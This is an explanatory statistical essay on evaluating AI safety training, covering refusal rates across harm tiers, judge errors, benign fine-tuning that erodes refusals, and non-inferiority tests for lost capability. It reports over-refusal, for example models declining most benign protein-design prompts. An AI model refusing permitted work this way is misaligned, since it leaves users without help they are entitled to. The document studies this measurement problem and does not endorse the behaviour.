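*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's change from refusal training, which teaches a model to comply or decline based on the request, to safe-completion training, which judges the model's answer. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward, and a safe explanation or alternative can get more than a bare refusal.

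The researchers tested both kinds of model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt from each model. A language model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use (unclear intent) or malicious. Language models also graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

A safe-completion model and a refusal-trained model had the same architecture, pretraining data and training apart from the safety method. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful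 in 30%.

The other pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

The two models in the first pair share a starting point but received different kinds of safety training, so comparing them can't show what safety training does to a base model. The helpfulness scores also aren't paired differences, because each model's average covers only the prompts it answered safely, and those prompts differ between the two models. Scoring unsafe answers as zero would keep every prompt in the comparison. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions.

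### Three tiers of biology prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals directly on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ mainly in the target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls in the dual-use version. Nineteen models answered each of the 141 prompts five times in May 2026, and a panel of language models classified the answers.

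| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6. This is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after comparison, but successive releases may not share a starting checkpoint. The increase also may not come from the model itself, because most of the Anthropic models' refusals in a follow-up test were notices from a content filter in the company's interface. Weidener and colleagues interpret their results as describing the whole service.

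### Fine-tuning from a fixed starting model

The best-controlled comparison runs in the opposite direction, starting from models that already refused most harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight such chat models 15 times each on ordinary data, using five datasets and three random seeds. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The team also made 18 versions of two of the models by retraining all the weights.

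Every fine-tuned version received the same 288 harmful requests as its starting model. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% in nine of its 15 LoRA versions, and Ministral-8B's rose from 24.3% to as much as 91.7%. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning on general instructions and coding examples. Fine-tuning on maths problems or medical questions had little effect, except that maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

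A simple band is enough for differences of this size. A rise from 0.7% to 11.1% on 288 requests has a standard error of at most 1.9 points, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 138 versions. But three runs on the same data with different seeds typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. As with the LLaMA and BLOOM pairs, an interval calculated from one version's answers applies only to that version. Cao and colleagues graded answers only to harmful requests, so the results cover only the harmful end of a refusal curve.

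### Why three tiers do not make a scale

Benign, dual-use and malicious are ordered categories, but neither OpenAI's study nor RefusalBench measures whether their categories are evenly spaced. OpenAI's study uses "dual-use" for its middle category, based on the user's apparent intent, while RefusalBench uses it for its top tier, based on the protein. Requests also vary a great deal within a tier. The four Anthropic models in RefusalBench refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of benign prompts about designing an enzyme.

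To fit a straight line across the tiers, an evaluator has to number them, and numbering them 1, 2 and 3, for example, treats the steps between them as equal. The large-sample constant for the line's 95% band is 2.45. Comparing the two models separately within each tier requires neither the line nor the numbering, and the Bonferroni constant for three comparisons is smaller, at 2.39.

A line can still produce a narrower result, as it did in the 1,000-prompt example. With three tiers of equal size and constant noise, its standard error is 42% smaller in the middle tier and 9% smaller in the outer two than when each tier is estimated separately. This gain in precision depends on the steps between tiers being equal.

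Weidener and colleagues counted a prompt as refused if most of its five answers were refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had not, and no prompt changed in the other direction. The intervals in the table are calculated from those counts, and the band accounts for the fact that the three prompts in each set share a task.

| Tier | Newly refused | Change | Separate intervals | Band around a straight line |
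|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 21 of 47 | +45 points | +27 to +62 | +24 to +53 |
| Borderline | 2 of 47 | +4 points | −3 to +11 | +10 to +22 |
| Dual-use | 0 of 47 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −10 to −2 |

Using the band, we would conclude that refusals fell on dual-use prompts, although both releases refused every such prompt every time. We would also conclude that refusals rose by at least 10 points on borderline prompts, where only two prompts changed. The separate intervals avoid both mistakes, but the zero-width interval in the last row has a different problem.

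With four tiers, Bonferroni's constant rises to 2.50, which is larger than the band's, but the band still assumes the tiers are equally spaced. Giving each tier its own coefficient would remove that assumption but raise the Scheffé constant to 3.08, so separate comparisons would be better.

### What a harm score would need

A band becomes worthwhile if requests have a finely graded harm score and there are enough prompts at every level, especially in the middle. Raters should assign the scores without seeing either model's answers. Random errors in the scores would flatten the difference curve, as errors in task length do, and one-sided errors would shift it. For example, Yuan and colleagues say their classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

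Raters need to agree on the categories, and in *OpenSafeIntent* four annotators confirmed the intended category for about 98% of the dual-use prompts. This shows that people can sort requests into three groups, but not how far apart the groups are. An evaluator could fit a spline instead of a line and check that the conclusions still hold when part of the scale is stretched.

The score must also predict the result better than the wording does. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each dual-use request. On average, the answers were all safe for 53% of the requests, all unsafe for 21% and mixed for 25%. If rephrasing a request can change the result this often, one wording per request is a noisy basis for detecting small steps in harm. The evaluator should use several wordings of each request and treat them as a cluster.

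Finally, requests with the same score should respond to safety training in roughly the same way. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, give reason to doubt this. They analysed the results of 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, one of the test sets in Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, to see whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which requests. A statistical model with three tendencies predicted held-out results clearly better than the best statistical model with only one.

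The three tendencies concerned direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Across language models, the first two correlated at 0.79, but their correlations with the third were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorized. Safety training could easily change one of these tendencies more than another, so a single curve for all three would depend on the benchmark's mix of requests.

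They also matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal and looked for requests on which the two groups still differed. To control the family-wise error rate, they set the cutoff using the largest statistic from each of 5,000 simulated datasets, the same principle as the sup-t band. Thirteen requests exceeded the cutoff, but only one did when they matched the models within each kind of request. Part of the apparent difference between the developers may therefore come from combining several behaviours in one score, though real differences in particular areas remain possible.

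### Rates near 0% and 100%

If a model refuses none of 100 prompts, the usual standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whatever the critical constant. But a model with a true refusal rate of 3% would refuse none of 100 prompts about 5% of the time.

Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed rate. It contains every rate p that satisfies

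|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

When a model refuses none of n prompts, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), or 3.7% for 100 prompts. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives 3.6%. To cover three tiers simultaneously, the evaluator can replace 1.96 with 2.39 in Wilson's formula, which raises the limit to 5.4%.

Weidener and colleagues use Wilson's interval but treat repeated answers to one prompt as independent. As a check, they wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and each model answered each prompt five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, for which the published interval is 95.1% to 100%. If the five answers to a prompt always agree, there are only 15 independent results, and the lower limit falls to 79.6%.

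Intervals for paired differences need a similar correction. The two Claude releases had the same refusal outcome on every dual-use prompt, so the separate interval had no width. Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend adding one artificial disagreement in each direction, which widens the interval to about 7 points either side of zero. Another option is Robert Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals and allows for the pairing.

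A band in log-odds does not avoid the problem, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Weidener and colleagues encountered this when they used logistic regression to compare Anthropic's models with the others. The Anthropic models refused every dual-use prompt, so the researchers repeated the analysis without that tier. The estimated odds ratio for refusal fell from 21 to 13.

Test sets can also become less useful as pass rates approach 100%. Stewart and colleagues examined four HELM Safety sets that measure responses to harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, and the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. If a base model passes 94 of 100 items, safety training can improve its result on only six. A narrow interval around zero for the change in pass rate would then show little about harder requests. However, a saturated set can still reveal damage.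 Most of Cao and colleagues' starting models complied with very few requests, so compliance had plenty of room to rise.

### Partial answers, redirection and unusable text

A refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *RefusalBench* counts direct refusals and unresponsive answers in its methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in its tables. An indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a modified version of it. On dual-use prompts, the refusal rate of GPT-5.4 Mini is 42% by the definition in the tables and 31% by the definition in the methods section. An evaluator who applied one definition to the base model and the other to its safety-tuned version could find an 11-point difference even if both models gave the same responses.

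Models with similar refusal rates can also differ in how fully they comply. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use prompts and MiniMax M2.7 refused 14%, but MiniMax complied fully with 65% of the prompts and Gemini with only 16%. Gemini partially complied with another 64%, leaving out substantial parts or adding caveats.

Uppaal and colleagues found that some kinds of partial answer were much safer than others. Answers that discussed the risky topic only in general terms were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that were unsafe 19% of the time. These results are evidence against placing partial answers halfway between refusal and compliance. An evaluator who combined both kinds of partial answer as "partial compliance" would lose the distinction that safe-completion training is meant to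 produce.

Base models add another complication because they often produce text that can't count as an answer, as Zhou and colleagues found. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that a base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on how its answer happens to begin. A single refusal rate can therefore mislead.

Suppose a base model refuses 20% of harmful requests, complies with 30% and produces unusable text for the other 50%. After safety training, it refuses 65% and complies with 35%. Refusals have risen by 45 points, but users also receive slightly more harmful help. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and reporting compliance. An evaluator who plots a refusal curve should also plot a compliance curve and control a single error rate across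 both.

### When the judge misreads one model

Language models usually grade the answers in these studies, and they make mistakes. Let r be a model's true refusal rate at some level of harm. Suppose the judge recognizes a share s of its refusals and wrongly labels a share f of its other answers as refusals. The measured rate is then

s·r + f·(1 − r)

If s and f are the same for both models, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true one, so the judge's errors shrink a real difference but can't create one. If s or f differs between the models, their measured refusal rates can differ even when they refuse equally often.

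In another constructed example, both models refuse the same 600 of 1,000 requests. The base model says "I can't help with that", and the judge recognizes 99% of its refusals. The safety-tuned model explains the danger and suggests alternatives, and the judge recognizes 85% of its refusals. The judge never mistakes another answer for a refusal. The measured rates are 59.4% and 51.0%, and an interval with the constant for three tiers shows a fall of 6.2 to 10.6 points. Any valid band would show this difference, because the curve it estimates includes the judge's error. More prompts would narrow the band without removing that error.

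The error would also be larger for more harmful requests. If the true refusal rate rises from 5% on the mildest requests to 95% on the most harmful, the false fall in refusals grows from 0.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Safety training would then appear to have weakened the model where refusal matters most.

Weidener and colleagues found an error of this kind in their follow-up test of five models. One of the three judges labelled 58% of the answers it was given "unresponsive", while the other two applied that label to 17% and 11%. Many of the answers labelled unresponsive were long technical responses from Mistral, Amazon and DeepSeek models. The Anthropic models were almost unaffected because most of their refusals came from the content filter and never reached the judges. The researchers removed "unresponsive" from their definition of refusal for that test.

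Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers harder to judge. Cao and colleagues had two judges decide whether each answer complied with the request. The judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from the LoRA versions of seven of the models, but on only 93.3% from versions with all their weights retrained, whose answers were less fluent.

Judges may also be less accurate at some levels of harm than at others. Uppaal and colleagues compared their judge with four people on one model's answers to 120 prompts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the judge's scores were 0.71 lower than people's on dual-use prompts and 0.08 lower on benign and malicious ones. A difference between two models could therefore look smaller on dual-use prompts than it is.

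The evaluator can fix this by having people label a random sample of each model's answers in each tier, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The evaluator can then use these labels to estimate s and f for each model and correct the measured rates. With 200 labelled answers from the safety-tuned model in the example, 120 of them refusals, the estimate of s has a standard error of 3.3 points. This adds about 2.3 points of error to the corrected refusal rate, while the original difference had a standard error of only 0.9 points. The bootstrap should therefore resample the human labels along with the prompts. At this point, adding human labels would improve the comparison more than adding prompts.

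## Certifying that safety training cost no capability

Developers who make a model safer usually also want to claim that it still does ordinary work as well as before. Researchers call the capability lost in safety training the "safety tax", a term from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Showing that no important capability was lost requires a different test from detecting a loss, and usually many more prompts.

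### Experiments on the safety tax

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Each DirectRefusal example contains the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long chains of reasoning. The table shows the results for one model, s1.1-32B.

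| Test | Questions | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 1,000 | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

The paper does not name the version of GPQA, but every GPQA score in it is a multiple of 1/198, which fits the 198-question GPQA Diamond. On the same test, DirectRefusal lowered the other two models' scores by about 15 points each, and SafeChain lowered them by 1 and 8 points.

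The paper gives no error bars, but its scores allow a rough check. DirectRefusal's losses on GPQA and MATH500 and SafeChain's loss of 21 problems on MATH500 would be significant however many questions the two versions of s1.1-32B disagreed on. SafeChain's loss of 14 questions on GPQA would be significant only if the versions disagreed on fewer than about a quarter of the questions. Its loss of three AIME problems is too small to be significant.

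In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training reduced capability because the training text was unlike the model's own, so they had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, MATH500, 1,319 school maths problems and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7%, a loss of about 9 points, after training on the rewritten ones.

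Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on the original DirectRefusal examples. Its MATH500 score fell to 74.4%, whereas in the earlier study it fell to 48.8%. Differences in training, grading or the limit on answer length could explain the gap, and an error bar for the choice of questions would not account for any of them.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning and remove the part of each safety update that conflicts with an update for better reasoning. They describe their method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", which they define as the fall in average performance. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five tests went from 65.5% to 64.8%, but the score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Because they measure the safety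 tax by an average, gains on easy prompts can hide a loss on hard ones.

These three studies report their main results without error bars and don't split them by difficulty. Omitting error bars is common in the field. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Comparing benchmarks gives only weak evidence of how the loss varies with difficulty. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that two sets of safety examples did the most damage on hard competition problems. SafeChain's losses in the table follow the same pattern, but DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score most on MATH500, where the model's initial score was highest. The benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format, so their scores do not form a difference curve.

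### Why a band that includes zero is not enough

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts under the assumptions of the earlier constructed example, and safety training really caused a 4-point loss on the hardest prompts. The band for difficulties from 0 to 10 extends about 6 points either side of the fitted line at x = 10, so it includes zero there about 80% of the time. A developer who treated a band that includes zero as evidence of no loss would therefore usually miss a real one. With fewer prompts, the band would be wider and the mistake more likely, so this way of reading the band favors developers who use small benchmarks.

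*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same problem in claims that compressing a model does not harm it. None of 16 such claims in papers, model cards and vendors' documents stated in advance how large a loss would still count as negligible. The paper also examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. About 70% of the comparisons for older models and 78% for newer ones showed no significant difference but also could not rule out a difference of 2 points or more.

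To claim that safety training caused no important loss of capability, a developer has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still not matter. The safety-tuned model is non-inferior across the range if its loss is below the margin at every difficulty. Equivalence also requires any gain to be smaller than the margin.

A loss can be statistically significant and still be within the margin. If Sun and colleagues used all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, the 1.3-point loss for DeepSeek-R1 is at least three standard errors from zero. But if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 22% of the questions, we could also conclude that the average loss was below 2 points. Both calculations treat the questions as independent.

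### Why pointwise limits are enough

A developer who searches the range of difficulties and then claims a loss somewhere needs a simultaneous band, because an error at any difficulty could produce a false claim. Ordinary one-sided confidence limits, with no correction for the number of difficulties, are enough to claim that the loss is below the margin everywhere.

Let ℓ(x) be the true loss at difficulty x, which is −d(x), and let m be the margin. The upper 95% limit on the loss is

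U(x) = estimated loss + 1.645 × standard error

At any difficulty chosen in advance, U(x) is below the true loss only 5% of the time. The developer claims non-inferiority only if U(x) is below m at every difficulty.

Suppose that the claim is false. The true loss is then at least m at some difficulty, x*. The developer can make the false claim only if U(x*) is also below m, which means that

U(x*) < m ≤ ℓ(x*)

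The limit at x* is therefore below the true loss there, which happens at most 5% of the time. x* is unknown, but it depends only on the true curve and not on the data, so it counts as a difficulty chosen in advance. Requiring the model to pass at all the other difficulties can only make a false claim less likely.

This is an intersection-union test. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) describes it alongside the union-intersection test, which corresponds to searching for a loss. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021) uses the same rule, concluding that one treatment is not inferior to the best of several others only if every comparison passes. The rule needs no correction there either.

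Some tests for whole curves use simultaneous bands anyway. *The wild bootstrap for multivariate Nelson–Aalen estimators* (Bluhmki, Dobler and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a curve of accumulated risk over time is equivalent to a reference curve by checking that a simultaneous band stays within the margins. The band is valid but wider than necessary, because the claim requires only the limit at x* to be correct. *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters* (2019) instead uses a bootstrap test based on the largest estimated gap between two curves. This test gains power when the curves have some parameters in common.

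The pointwise argument supports only the claim about the whole range. If the limits are below the margin at some difficulties and above it at others, claiming non-inferiority wherever they are below is again a search and requires a one-sided band. The developer can instead decide in advance to start with the easiest prompts and work upward, stopping at the first difficulty where the limit reaches the margin. The developer can then claim non-inferiority, at the 5% level, for every difficulty before that point. A false claim would require the limit to be wrong at the easiest difficulty where the true loss reaches the margin, and the true curve determines that difficulty too.

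The same logic applies to several benchmarks or tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer good answers to deliberately worsened ones, which is not safety training. Yuan then tested the model for equivalence within 5 points on three tasks with 160 items each. Yuan planned to claim that capability was preserved only if the model passed on all three tasks, so the tests needed no correction for multiple comparisons. The table shows the results across eight training runs, with intervals that account for the choice of items.

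| Task | Change | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from financial filings | −0.6 points | −1.8 to +0.9 | Yes |
| Writing a command for a software tool | −3.5 points | −5.3 to −2.0 | Not shown |
| Sorting requests into five categories | −30.2 points | −34.9 to −25.5 | No |

The overall claim failed, so Yuan reported each task separately. The intersection-union argument does not cover picking out the one task of three that passed, but the extraction result is far enough inside the margin to pass even with a Bonferroni correction. In the second row, the interval excludes zero and extends past 5 points, so the data show a loss but do not show that it was acceptably small.

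### Only the ends of a straight line matter

If the difference curve is a straight line, the developer has to check only the easiest and hardest prompts. A line that is below the margin at both ends is below it everywhere in between. The same is true of the upper limit U(x), because it is the sum of a straight line and a standard error that curves upward, so its largest value is always at one end.

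This shortcut depends heavily on the line being straight. In the earlier example with two logistic curves, the loss was about 1 point at each end but 12 points in the middle. With a 2-point margin and a large enough benchmark, a correctly fitted curve would pass at both ends, and checking only the ends would miss the larger loss between them. With a spline or logistic model, the developer has to compute the limit on a fine grid and use the largest value.

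### How many prompts it takes

Assume again that the residual standard deviation is 0.40 and that difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 10. With n independent prompts, the standard error at either end of the line is

0.40 × √(4/n) = 0.80/√n

Suppose safety training changed nothing and the margin is 2 points. The model passes at one end if the estimated loss there is at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. This happens 90% of the time if the margin equals 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. The chance of failing is then 10% at each end, so the model passes at both ends at least 80% of the time. Setting 2.927 × 0.80/√n equal to 0.02 gives n ≈ 13,700.

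| What the developer wants to show | Critical constant | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss below 2 points | 1.645 | 2,500 |
| Loss below 2 points at every difficulty, with pointwise limits | 1.645 | 13,700 |
| The same, with a one-sided band | 2.14 | 18,700 |
| The same, with a two-sided band | 2.42 | 21,900 |

A two-sided band would therefore require 60% more prompts to support the same claim. The margin m matters even more, because the number of prompts is proportional to 1/m². A 5-point margin takes about 2,200 prompts. If training lowered performance by 1 point at every difficulty, only 1 point of the 2-point margin would remain, and the developer would need about 55,000 prompts.

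The other complications from the constructed example also change the original total of 13,700 prompts. If disagreement rises from 2% on the easiest prompts to 30% on the hardest, the developer needs about 14,600. If the original design instead uses clusters of 20 prompts of equal difficulty, with a design effect of 2.9, the developer needs about 39,700. Sampling five answers per prompt would reduce the original total to about 4,900 if prediction noise makes up 80% of the variance, as assumed earlier.

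Few benchmarks are that large. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and the same assumptions, the standard error is 5.7 points at each end of the difficulty range. Even if the fitted difference were zero everywhere, losses of about 9 points on the hardest questions and nearly 5 points at medium difficulty would still be possible.

The residual deviation of 0.40 corresponds to two models that disagree on 16% of prompts, and the number of prompts needed is proportional to that rate. If a gentler method of safety training produced only 5% disagreement, about 4,300 prompts would be enough. Singh found that disagreement, not benchmark difficulty, determines how many questions are needed. Certifying an average difference below 2 points for a typical compressed model would take 2,164 questions from MMLU but only 749 from GPQA, where disagreement was lower. These totals give the stated 80% power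 for non-inferiority. For equivalence, which has to pass in both directions, the same formula gives only 60% power, and reaching 80% would take about 39% more questions.

One result from Xie and colleagues comes close to certifying that no capability was lost. When they trained only a small set of added weights on the rewritten examples, the 7-billion-parameter model became much safer and its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.5 points. With 12,032 independent questions, this is enough to show that the average loss was below 2 points, however many answers changed. The MATH500 score fell by 0.6 points, but the same conclusion would hold there only if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 4% of the problems. Neither result rules out a larger loss on the hardest questions.

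### Who sets the margin, and when

A margin chosen after the results are known certifies nothing, because it can be set wide enough for any model to pass. If the upper limit on the capability loss is 6.8 points, for example, the developer can announce that losses below 7 points do not matter.

The objection applies to calling the loss "negligible", but not to reporting an upper limit on it. *Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses* (2016) proves that the largest of the pointwise limits is a valid confidence limit on the largest difference between two curves. The developer can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the loss is below 6.8 points at every difficulty, without setting a margin first. Readers can compare that figure with the loss they would accept. However, the developer can't present the result as having passed a test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026)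 makes this distinction by calling limits derived from the data "exclusion bounds" rather than declarations of equivalence.

Some recent studies handle the timing of the margin choice well. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) fixed a 5-point margin before testing whether models stay accurate when someone challenges their answers. The tuned model passed, with an interval from −1.5 to +6.1 points, and the base model failed, with an interval from −28.8 to −13.5. In *PRISM* (2026), all five comparisons were within a 7-point margin, but a reviewer suggested the margin after the main results were known, so the paper labels the analysis exploratory.

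Readers also need a way to check when the developer chose the margin. Yuan set the 5-point margin after pilot runs with two of the eight random seeds and before running the other six. But the files recording this became public only in October 2026, about four months after the dates on them, and no outside party had confirmed those dates. A developer can avoid such doubts by publishing the margin, the difficulty range, the curve to be fitted and the grading rules in a dated registry before running the models.

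The grading rules belong there because they can matter more than the margin. When Singh changed only the software that extracts the final answer from a model's text, one model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 23% to 57%. If safety training changes how a model writes its answers, strict grading could make the new format look like a large loss of ability.

A margin can be published early and still be unreasonable. Yuan acknowledges choosing 5 points by personal judgment, with no external standard behind it. Developers have an interest in generous margins, so the people who deal with the consequences of wrong answers, such as customers or a regulator, are better placed to set them. They may want a tighter margin on prompts where the base model rarely makes mistakes, because a small loss matters more there. The proof also holds when the margin varies with difficulty, so a hospital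 could allow a loss of half a point on routine questions and 3 points on the hardest.
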